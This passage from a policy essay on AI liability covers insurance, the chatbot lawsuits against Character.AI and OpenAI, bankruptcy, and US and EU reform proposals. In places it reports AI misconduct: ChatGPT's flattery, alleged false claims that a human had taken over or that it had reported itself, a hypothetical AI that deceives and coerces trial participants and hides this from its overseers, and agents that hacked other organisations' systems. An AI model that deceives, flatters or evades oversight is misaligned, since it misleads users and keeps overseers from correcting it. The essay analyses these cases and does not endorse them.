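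The new standard exclusions might not affect the hypothetical hospital, because its alarm predicts a risk and generates no text or images, and because malpractice claims usually fall under professional liability insurance, not a general policy. The exclusions would be more likely to apply to a hospital chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice. An absolute exclusion in the professional policy could remove cover for both the alarm and the chatbot.

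Losing insurance cover gives a wealthy company more reason to prevent injuries, because it has to pay for them itself. The loss has less effect on a clinic with $200,000 in assets, which couldn't pay a $1 million claim. Its patients lose the insurer who would have paid them. Under Berkley's wording, adopting good AI procedures doesn't restore a company's cover.

Other insurers sell AI cover. The start-up Armilla began doing so with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and Munich Re does too, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

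Some of this cover depends on testing. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and its chief executive told the Financial Times that the policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with its own safety standard and independent audits. Such terms give customers a reason to measure performance and keep the results. They give customers much less reason to use a model that people can understand, since an insurer can count a chatbot's errors without knowing what caused them.

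### Do insurers make anyone safer?

An insurer that pays for injuries has a reason to prevent them. It could act as a private regulator by inspecting AI systems, refusing to cover the worst and charging careful companies less. Rappaport (2017) found that liability insurers do something like this with American police departments, shaping their training and use-of-force policies.

Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. By 1990 they had reviewed 1,541 claims and found that breathing problems caused about a third of the injuries, and that better monitoring would have prevented most of those. By then hospitals were adopting devices that continuously measure a patient's oxygen, and some insurers offered discounts to doctors who used them. The records that insurers had kept to fight or settle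 claims became part of the evidence for safer care.

In other areas, insurers have done much less. Baker and Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy insurance for company directors and reported in 2007 that insurers did almost nothing to monitor how those companies were run. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer that pays to discover which precautions work can't easily stop its competitors from copying them, and it eventually collects lower premiums from safer customers.

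Cyber insurers have had particular trouble learning from attacks on their customers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers routinely refused to give insurers written findings from the investigations they were paying for. The lawyers feared that sharing the findings would end legal privilege, though no court had squarely decided whether it would. The insurers were partly responsible, because many of their emergency telephone lines connect a hacked customer directly to a law firm.

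AI insurers start with far fewer claims to study than the anaesthetists had. If lawyers also keep the causes of those claims from being written down, insurers will largely have to guess what prices and conditions to set.

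## What did chatbot companies change after they were sued?

Chatbot makers have already faced the kind of claims that AI insurers are trying to price, so we can compare their products before and after a suit. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced safety measures on the day a bereaved family first sued them. Over the next two years they added content filters, crisis messages, parental controls, age limits and a little human review. Neither has announced a way for a family to find out why a model produced a particular reply.

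### Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The day she sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes another feature, a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line if they type certain words. The company said in its announcement that the pop-up was already running, so it was introduced after the boy's death but before the lawsuit.

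Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. That week the company announced a separate model for teenagers, which it said it had developed over the past month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). By that account, the work began after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one. The company also promised a notice after an hour of use and clearer reminders that the chatbot wasn't a real person. In March 2025 it added optional activity reports for parents, though THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) notes that a teenager could cut off a parent's access at any time.

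Character.AI announced the largest change on 29 October 2025. It said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, and would limit their time until then. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that after the ban a feature called Stories still let minors set up explicit and romantic scenes between AI characters.

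Garcia had also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, whom Google had hired back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, Google and the founders had agreed to settle her case. They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reports that the terms of those settlements were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

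### OpenAI

OpenAI made two changes before any family had sued it over a suicide. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after about a week because the update flattered users too much. On 4 August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to the family's *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it would soon introduce parental controls. It released them on 29 September. Once a parent and teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case before deciding whether to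 alert the parent.

OpenAI also said in its August statement that human reviewers read conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. The reviewers could ban the account and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. Which cases reach the police depends heavily on where the company sets that threshold. In 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the case didn't qualify. After that decision became public, the company promised Canadian officials it would change its referral rules.

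OpenAI also loosened some safeguards. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* reports. Seven more suits followed in November. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour so that it could apply teenage settings to people who hadn't given their real age. In February it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, giving low usage as a reason. It had tried to drop the model the previous August but restored it within days because users complained.

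More people sued in 2026, and not all of the suits were about suicide. In April a woman alleged that ChatGPT had helped her former boyfriend stalk her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over alleged psychosis.

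### Google

Google's legal exposure has grown more slowly. In November 2026, parents in North Carolina sued the company because their 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI tools on a school laptop. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that Google switched off AI tools and Google Search by default for school pupils' accounts that same week. A school that turns Search back on must also accept its AI features.

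### What kinds of change are missing?

The table sorts the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI by what they do.

| Kind of change | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated safeguard | Separate model for teenagers, stricter filters, crisis pop-up | Model retraining, detection of distress |
| Restriction of access | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Quiet hours, age estimates, retirement of GPT-4o |
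| Warning | Time notices, reminders that the chatbot isn't a person | Break reminders |
| Human oversight | Activity reports for parents | Staff review of possible self-harm by teenagers and of threats to others |
| Explanation of a particular reply | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI has explained its models' behaviour in general terms. In May 2025 it wrote that the withdrawn update had gone wrong partly because it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The explanation is useful, but OpenAI gave it after users had posted examples of absurd flattery, almost four months before the Raines sued.

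The suits gave the companies little reason to learn how their models work, since a company can fix the problems Garcia complained about, such as missing age checks, without that knowledge. A ban on minors also affected relatively few of Character.AI's users, since under 10 percent of its 20 million monthly users said they were minors.

Automated safeguards also help companies in court. In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint by saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It denied that the chatbot caused his death. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, and that nobody intervened. At five minutes per message, a person could have reviewed those 23 in under two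 hours.

Other claimants allege that ChatGPT described human oversight that didn't exist. In one case it produced a message saying that a person would take over the conversation, and in another it told a user that it had reported its own conduct to OpenAI's staff. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*, published by a Christian advocacy group, says that the chatbot could not make such a report.

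### Did the suits cause the changes?

Many of the changes came soon after a suit, but by 2025 the companies were under pressure from several directions at once.

| Change | Earlier suits | Other pressure around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's new limits for minors, October 2024 | Garcia's, the same day | Press enquiries about the death |
| Character.AI's teenage model, December 2024 | Garcia's, seven weeks earlier; the Texas suit, the same week | Texas's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the announcement |
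| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines', five weeks earlier | A letter from 44 attorneys general, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI's ban, October 2025 | Garcia's, a year earlier; three more, six weeks earlier | The FTC inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots, a bill in Congress to ban them for minors |
| Google's school settings, November 2026 | The North Carolina suit, the same week | Criticism from parents and schools |

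The evidence that lawsuits changed what chatbot companies did is strongest for late 2024, when Character.AI had few regulators to worry about and built its model for teenagers in the weeks after Garcia sued. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI released them six months after Character.AI introduced reports for parents, and only after being sued itself, which suggests that its own lawsuit mattered. But the attorneys general had written to chatbot companies the day before the Raines sued, and the controls came out only five weeks after the suit, so OpenAI may have started work on them earlier.

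Accounts differ on what prompted Character.AI's October 2025 ban. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the timing pointed to the lawsuits. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* credits political pressure and news reports. The company cited questions from regulators, and its chief executive denied that it was responding to specific safety concerns. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, called it "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. It is hard to give the lawsuits most of the credit, because Garcia's suit had already been pending for a year without producing a ban, while the bill in Congress was one day old.

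A better test is whether companies that hadn't faced comparable suits took similar measures, and some did. Meta was criticized in August 2025 after Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, and without a comparable suit over a death, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, though by then New Mexico was about to take it to trial over child safety on its social media platforms. Anthropic had barred under-18s from its Claude chatbot from the start, and by the end of 2025 it was showing crisis resources to users who seemed at risk.

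Liability may still have mattered, because Meta and Anthropic could read the complaints against their competitors. The suits also added to the other pressures, since Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing and their cases supplied much of the press coverage. The lawsuits may have had more influence by publicising the deaths than by threatening damages. If so, an earlier hearing might have changed more than a larger award.

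### What did the companies know?

Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal documents, but these suits have so far made few of them public. Garcia's case settled before trial, where lawyers would have presented such evidence. The suits against OpenAI allege that it released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025), but no court has tested that allegation.

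Some quotations in the complaints are weaker evidence than they look. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that senior safety staff at OpenAI complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that Altman agreed. The researcher Jan Leike wrote those words publicly when he left the company in May 2024, a few days after it announced GPT-4o. They support the claim that OpenAI neglected safety in general, but they don't show that anyone had warned it about GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, but OpenAI was describing only the update it withdrew in April 2025.

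OpenAI gave the clearest account of an ignored warning in its May 2025 explanation of the update. It said that some expert testers had found the update slightly "off" before its release, but that it had gone ahead because other tests and users' ratings looked good. A company lawyer who had worked on cyberattacks would probably have advised against writing this down, but OpenAI published it voluntarily, and claimants can now use it.

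### Did anyone become safer?

Nobody seems to have published an independent study of whether these changes reduced self-harm. The best figures come from OpenAI and measure what its models write. On a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI rated 91 percent of its updated model's responses as acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so neither rate applies to ordinary use, and better responses don't necessarily change what people do. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

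There is even less evidence about Character.AI's ban. The company promised to check ages with its own software and an outside firm's tools, but a Welsh government guide on the education site Hwb, written as the ban approached, warned that users could easily enter a false age. The ban also carried a risk. An expert interviewed by KQED wanted parents to watch their children closely that month because some suicidal behaviour had followed the sudden loss of a chatbot.

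Many of the further lawsuits concern conversations that took place before the new measures existed, so the lawsuits don't show that the measures failed. A useful study would compare teenagers who lost access with similar teenagers who kept it. It would need data that the companies hold.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but its accounts suggest that the business was unsustainable even without legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never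 exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even in its best month it would have lost over $4 million before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself considered legal costs a contributing cause but the business unsustainable without them.

The chatbots will probably outlast the company that made them. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general had opposed the sale, saying the data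 included 2.1 million minors' accounts. Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts.

The two bids total about $52 million, less than half of what the Miami jury decided the victims of one Tesla crash had lost. People with unpaid claims against Character.AI would have to share that money with the company's other creditors, and a bankruptcy court can let a buyer take a business free of most earlier claims. A start-up already losing $8 million a month has little reason to spend more on safety to avoid a judgment it could never pay.

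## Which changes to liability law would do more for explanation and oversight?

Under present rules, chatbot companies have responded to lawsuits by adding filters and age limits, and the hypothetical hospital saves money by keeping an alarm nobody can interpret. The table compares the present rules with two alternatives. As before, the alarm leads to 10 serious injuries a year, and the scorecard leads to 8 or 11, depending on how many of the scorecard's misses doctors catch. Each successful claim costs $1 million.

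| Liability rule | Alarm's victims who win | Scorecard's victims who win | Cost of alarm | Cost of scorecard (8 or 11 injuries) | Cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 10% | 30% | $1 million | $2.4 or $3.3 million | Always the alarm |
| Presumption of fault if the system is opaque | 60% | 30% | $6 million | $2.4 or $3.3 million | Always the scorecard |
| Strict liability | 60% | 60% | $6 million | $4.8 or $6.6 million | Whichever injures fewer people |

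The table's figures for the share of victims who win are invented. Strict liability leads the hospital to choose the safer tool only because the table assumes that victims are equally likely to win whichever tool harmed them.

### Strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. He argues that this rule would be easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care required in a highly technical field. It would also give developers a reason to look for new safety measures, whereas negligence law requires only established ones.

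Nobody yet has a fully reliable way to explain a complex model. Under negligence, a developer can wait for someone else to find one. Strict liability would give it a reason to find one itself, but only if explanations prevented injuries more cheaply than extra testing or hiring another nurse.

Strict liability could also make companies more willing to write down their mistakes. In the earlier example, an engineer's report on why the alarm missed certain patients raised the hospital's expected loss in one lawsuit by $400,000, while the resulting fix saved it only $40,000 a year. If 60 percent of victims won under strict liability, preventing the same four injuries would save $2.4 million a year. Proof of carelessness would matter much less, though the report might still help a family prove causation.

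Families would still have to notice the alarm's failure and prove that it caused the injury. If, as a result, only 30 percent of the alarm's victims won their cases, compared with 60 percent of the scorecard's, the alarm would cost the hospital $3 million, and the hospital would keep it even when the scorecard was safer. Strict liability therefore works much better if some other rule makes companies keep logs.

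Strict liability could also discourage hospitals from using warning tools. Suppose a hospital would have 30 serious injuries a year without an alarm, few of them caused by carelessness. If the alarm prevents 20, the hospital is strictly liable for the other 10, and it could avoid that liability by switching the alarm off. Weil would reward useful AI separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. That may work for a research laboratory, but a hospital would need to be paid roughly in proportion to the number of patients its alarm saved.

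### A stricter version of negligence

Choi and Ramakrishnan defend negligence because it directs attention to what developers did. Negligence also directs attention to human review, because a court deciding whether a hospital was careful has to ask how much time, information and authority its reviewers had. Under strict liability, the answers don't affect whether the hospital pays.

A company can satisfy a vague standard of careful review with a vague procedure. A statute could make the standard more exact by defining it in terms of results. For example, it could require the hospital to mix 100 old cases with known answers into its nurses' work each year and record how many of the alarm's errors the nurses catch. American airport security already does something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

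A family could then prove breach by showing that the hospital never ran the test or ignored a terrible result, and wouldn't need an expert to interpret the alarm. Someone outside the hospital would have to select the test cases, because the hospital could choose easy ones. This rule would greatly improve review and record-keeping, but would encourage explanation only where explanations helped nurses pass the test.

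### Presuming fault when a log or explanation is missing

A presumption against companies that can't explain their systems gives companies the strongest reason to explain them. It also does the most damage to useful opaque models, as the table shows. A company could still avoid the presumption by printing reasons that no court has tested.

A presumption of fault triggered by missing logs would cost companies less to comply with, because they can store the inputs, scores and old versions of an opaque alarm as easily as those of a scorecard. But the presumption has to be strong enough that companies don't gain by keeping no logs. If families could prove the alarm was at fault in 70 of 100 cases with complete logs, but would win only 60 without them, the company would lose fewer cases by keeping none.

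Lawmakers could limit the explanation rule to uses where an interpretable model performs about as well as an opaque one. A company that wanted to avoid the presumption would have to publish a comparison of the two models, including how many errors people caught with each. Some lenders already measure how much accuracy they lose by simplifying a model, so this requirement isn't unrealistic.

The EU's new product liability directive contains a limited form of the logging rule, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have also helped claimants prove their cases against deployers. The closest American proposal is in the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific one if defects normally cause such incidents and other causes alone don't explain this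 one. Like Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, this rule would help families suing over a chatbot's conduct more than the sepsis family.

### Protection from suits in return for disclosure

Some proposals offer companies a safe harbour, which is protection from lawsuits under certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers whose AI tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish technical information about their models. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", NBC News reported.

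Such a law could produce useful disclosures, like a notice that the alarm often misses patients on a certain heart medication. But general information about a model doesn't explain the score it gave one patient. The developer would also have less reason to fix a weakness after disclosing it, because the family could then sue only the doctor or hospital.

New York's hiring audits suggest that companies would publish the most flattering figures the rules allowed. A safe harbour would be harder to exploit if independent testers chose the test cases, and if a developer lost its protection when its alarm performed much worse in hospitals than the developer had reported.

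*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this approach the "carrot" and liability the "stick". The "net" is a scheme that compensates victims quickly without requiring proof of fault. Staff could then discuss errors more freely, but a developer would have little financial reason to prevent them unless its contributions to the scheme rose with the number of injuries.

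### Dean Ball's case for contracts

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2025), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that America has already tried to make companies safer through liability, and failed. By his account, buyers and sellers once settled by contract who would bear a loss. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars replaced much of this with strict liability, hoping to start a "race to the top" on safety. Ball calls the result a casino, in which a few victims win a great deal, most get nothing, and everyone pays higher prices. He writes that towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools, and that malpractice premiums rose by 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s.

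Ball wants legislators to change the law because he expects courts to extend tort liability to AI if they don't. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he suggests that a business using an AI agent and the company supplying it could each have an AI negotiate their contract. The terms would depend on the risk, so a florist might be promised more generous compensation than a hospital. In return for taking part, AI companies would be shielded from tort claims.

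Ball would pair these contracts with minimum transparency rules and, ideally, many independent organisations that test models. He argues that a doctor worried about malpractice learns more from a good evaluation of a model than from a law against using AI irresponsibly. The evidence on reviewers supports him, since people checked AI advice more carefully after a warning about its errors than after a reminder of their own responsibility.

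A hospital could bargain for logs, error rates and explanations, but it would pay only for those it found useful. The main weakness of relying on these contracts is that the patient takes no part in negotiating them. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay, asking what happens when a careless developer injures someone who has no contract with it. Ball says the contracts could provide for bystanders. But two companies have little reason to provide generously for a stranger unless the law makes them, and legislators would then have to decide what the stranger's injury is worth, which is much of what tort courts do now.

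Ball concedes that one of two compromises may be wiser in the near term. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for limits on their liability, or they could earn a safe harbour by following industry best practices. The safe harbour could do a lot for oversight if the practices included keeping logs and testing reviewers. Ball worries that courts would gradually erode the protection. It could also be too easy to earn, if the industry wrote practices it already follows.

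### Can a jury judge an AI model?

Ball distrusts juries on technical questions. His main example is a California groundskeeper who developed cancer after the weedkiller Roundup soaked him at work. A jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considered Roundup unlikely to cause cancer. The example is less one-sided than he suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

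Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty earlier and with less information. By the time a jury hears a case, a specific system has failed in a specific way, and both sides have brought experts.

A liability rule based on logs and measured results is easier for a jury to apply than one based on the quality of an explanation. Jurors can see that a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, or that a developer never measured missed cases among women, without understanding the model. They would find it much harder to decide which of two conflicting post-hoc explanations was right.

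### Does liability slow useful technology?

Galasso and Luo reject the simple view that "liability chills innovation". Their model compares a new technology with the one a company already uses:

*x* = (*b′* − *b*) + (*r* − *r′*)*H*

Here *x* is the company's effort to develop the new technology, measured as its chance of succeeding. *b′* and *b* are the profits from the new and old technologies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *r′* and *r* are the technologies' chances of injuring someone. *H* is again the expected cost of an injury.

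Suppose two new tools would each raise profit by 0.2. One raises the chance of injury by 0.1, and the other lowers it by 0.1. If liability, *H*, is 1, the company's effort is 0.1 on the riskier tool and 0.3 on the safer one. If *H* rises to 3, the company drops the riskier tool, because its calculated effort falls below zero, and raises its effort on the safer one to 0.5. In this example, the company still invents under higher liability, but it puts all its effort into the safer tool.

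The evidence shows the same distinction. Medical device patents fell when states capped malpractice damages, which suggests that the threat of suits had encouraged some inventions. In the medical implant industry, however, liability seems to have discouraged invention. Patents for implants and other medical devices rose in parallel until the implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Implant patents then immediately fell relative to the others, and the gap widened over time, apparently because manufacturers expected raw material suppliers to leave the market.

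Congress dealt with that problem narrowly in 1998 by exempting the suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing, producing, testing or distributing the implants. An equivalent for AI might protect a company that rents out computers, but not the alarm's developer. The hard case is a company whose general-purpose model someone else builds into an alarm. That company is further from the patient than the alarm's developer, but unlike a maker of raw plastic, it can test how its product behaves in medical use.

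Galasso and Luo also suggest that liability for users can improve products, because users then ask for designs that are safer and easier to learn. A hospital, for example, might ask for an alarm whose reasons a new nurse can understand. None of their evidence concerns AI, so it shows only that neither Ball's prediction nor its opposite holds everywhere.

### Harms too large to pay for

Damages stop deterring a company once the possible harm exceeds what it can pay. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. Weil's solution is for courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, a proposal he also makes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

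Weil imagines an AI that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. Suppose the court finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

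The award depends on a probability nobody knows how to measure. At 0.02 percent, each participant would get $2 million, and at 2 percent, $200 million. Weil acknowledges this problem and two legal obstacles. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, which these would exceed by a factor of 200.

Such awards would give a developer a strong reason to find out why its system had failed, since proof that the cause was an ordinary bug might save it $2 billion. They could also revive developers' fear of keeping written records, because an internal estimate of catastrophic risk would become the claimants' best evidence.

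Another limit, according to Weil, is that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do nothing to prevent large ones. A developer could train the system to stop coercing trial participants without learning whether it would still deceive people when more was at stake.

Ball agrees that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard such extreme losses. He suggests that collective insurance, like that of the US nuclear industry, might eventually cover them. Weil opposes copying the nuclear model, which caps what a plant's operator can owe. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for the most advanced AI. He would instead require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous.

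### What Congress is considering

Interest in liability grew in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts doubted that existing law was strong enough. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

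None of the proposals in the table is law.

| Proposal | Stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Senate bill, June 2025 | Shield developers that publish information about tools for professionals |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Treat AI as a product and make developers liable for careless design, among other faults |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, autumn 2026 | Make developers liable if they don't reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities |
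| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | House draft, December 2026 | Make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act would affect the sepsis alarm most. The law firm Hooper Lundy (2025) notes that the Act covers AI built into health care, and expects it could force developers to be more open about how they develop and deploy their tools. The Act also has a section on deployers, so the hospital could be liable too.

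The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would require supervision more directly than any damages claim, but it applies to how companies build advanced models, not how a hospital uses one. The act's liability rule would mostly encourage developers to keep records, because they would want proof that a user had asked for the harmful action. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

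Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test the models.

The agent bill has sponsors from both parties, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, but Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House in wanting new rules, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Over the summer, 11 AI bills passed committees, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

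Congress could also weaken liability by overriding state law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for developers as part of a bill that would also override state AI laws, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). But as of December, none of the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would override stronger state laws.

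Most tort law is state law, so the wording of any federal law that overrides state law matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state safety requirements for certain approved medical devices also barred patients' tort claims. A similar clause for AI could remove the claims that now give developers a reason to test their systems, even if it didn't mention lawsuits.

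### Europe's argument over a new liability act

The European Parliament debated the same question on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home and asked for an act that also covered testing and development.

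The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly taken the same view at a summit in Dublin that month. But the AI Act doesn't give injured people damages, and the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems.

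The phone charger comparison fits the product liability directive better than it fits claims against careless deployers. The directive already covers software, and those claims are the remaining gap. A new act would give hospitals a reason to make their reviews effective only if it covered human decisions based on an AI's advice. The withdrawn proposal left those decisions out.
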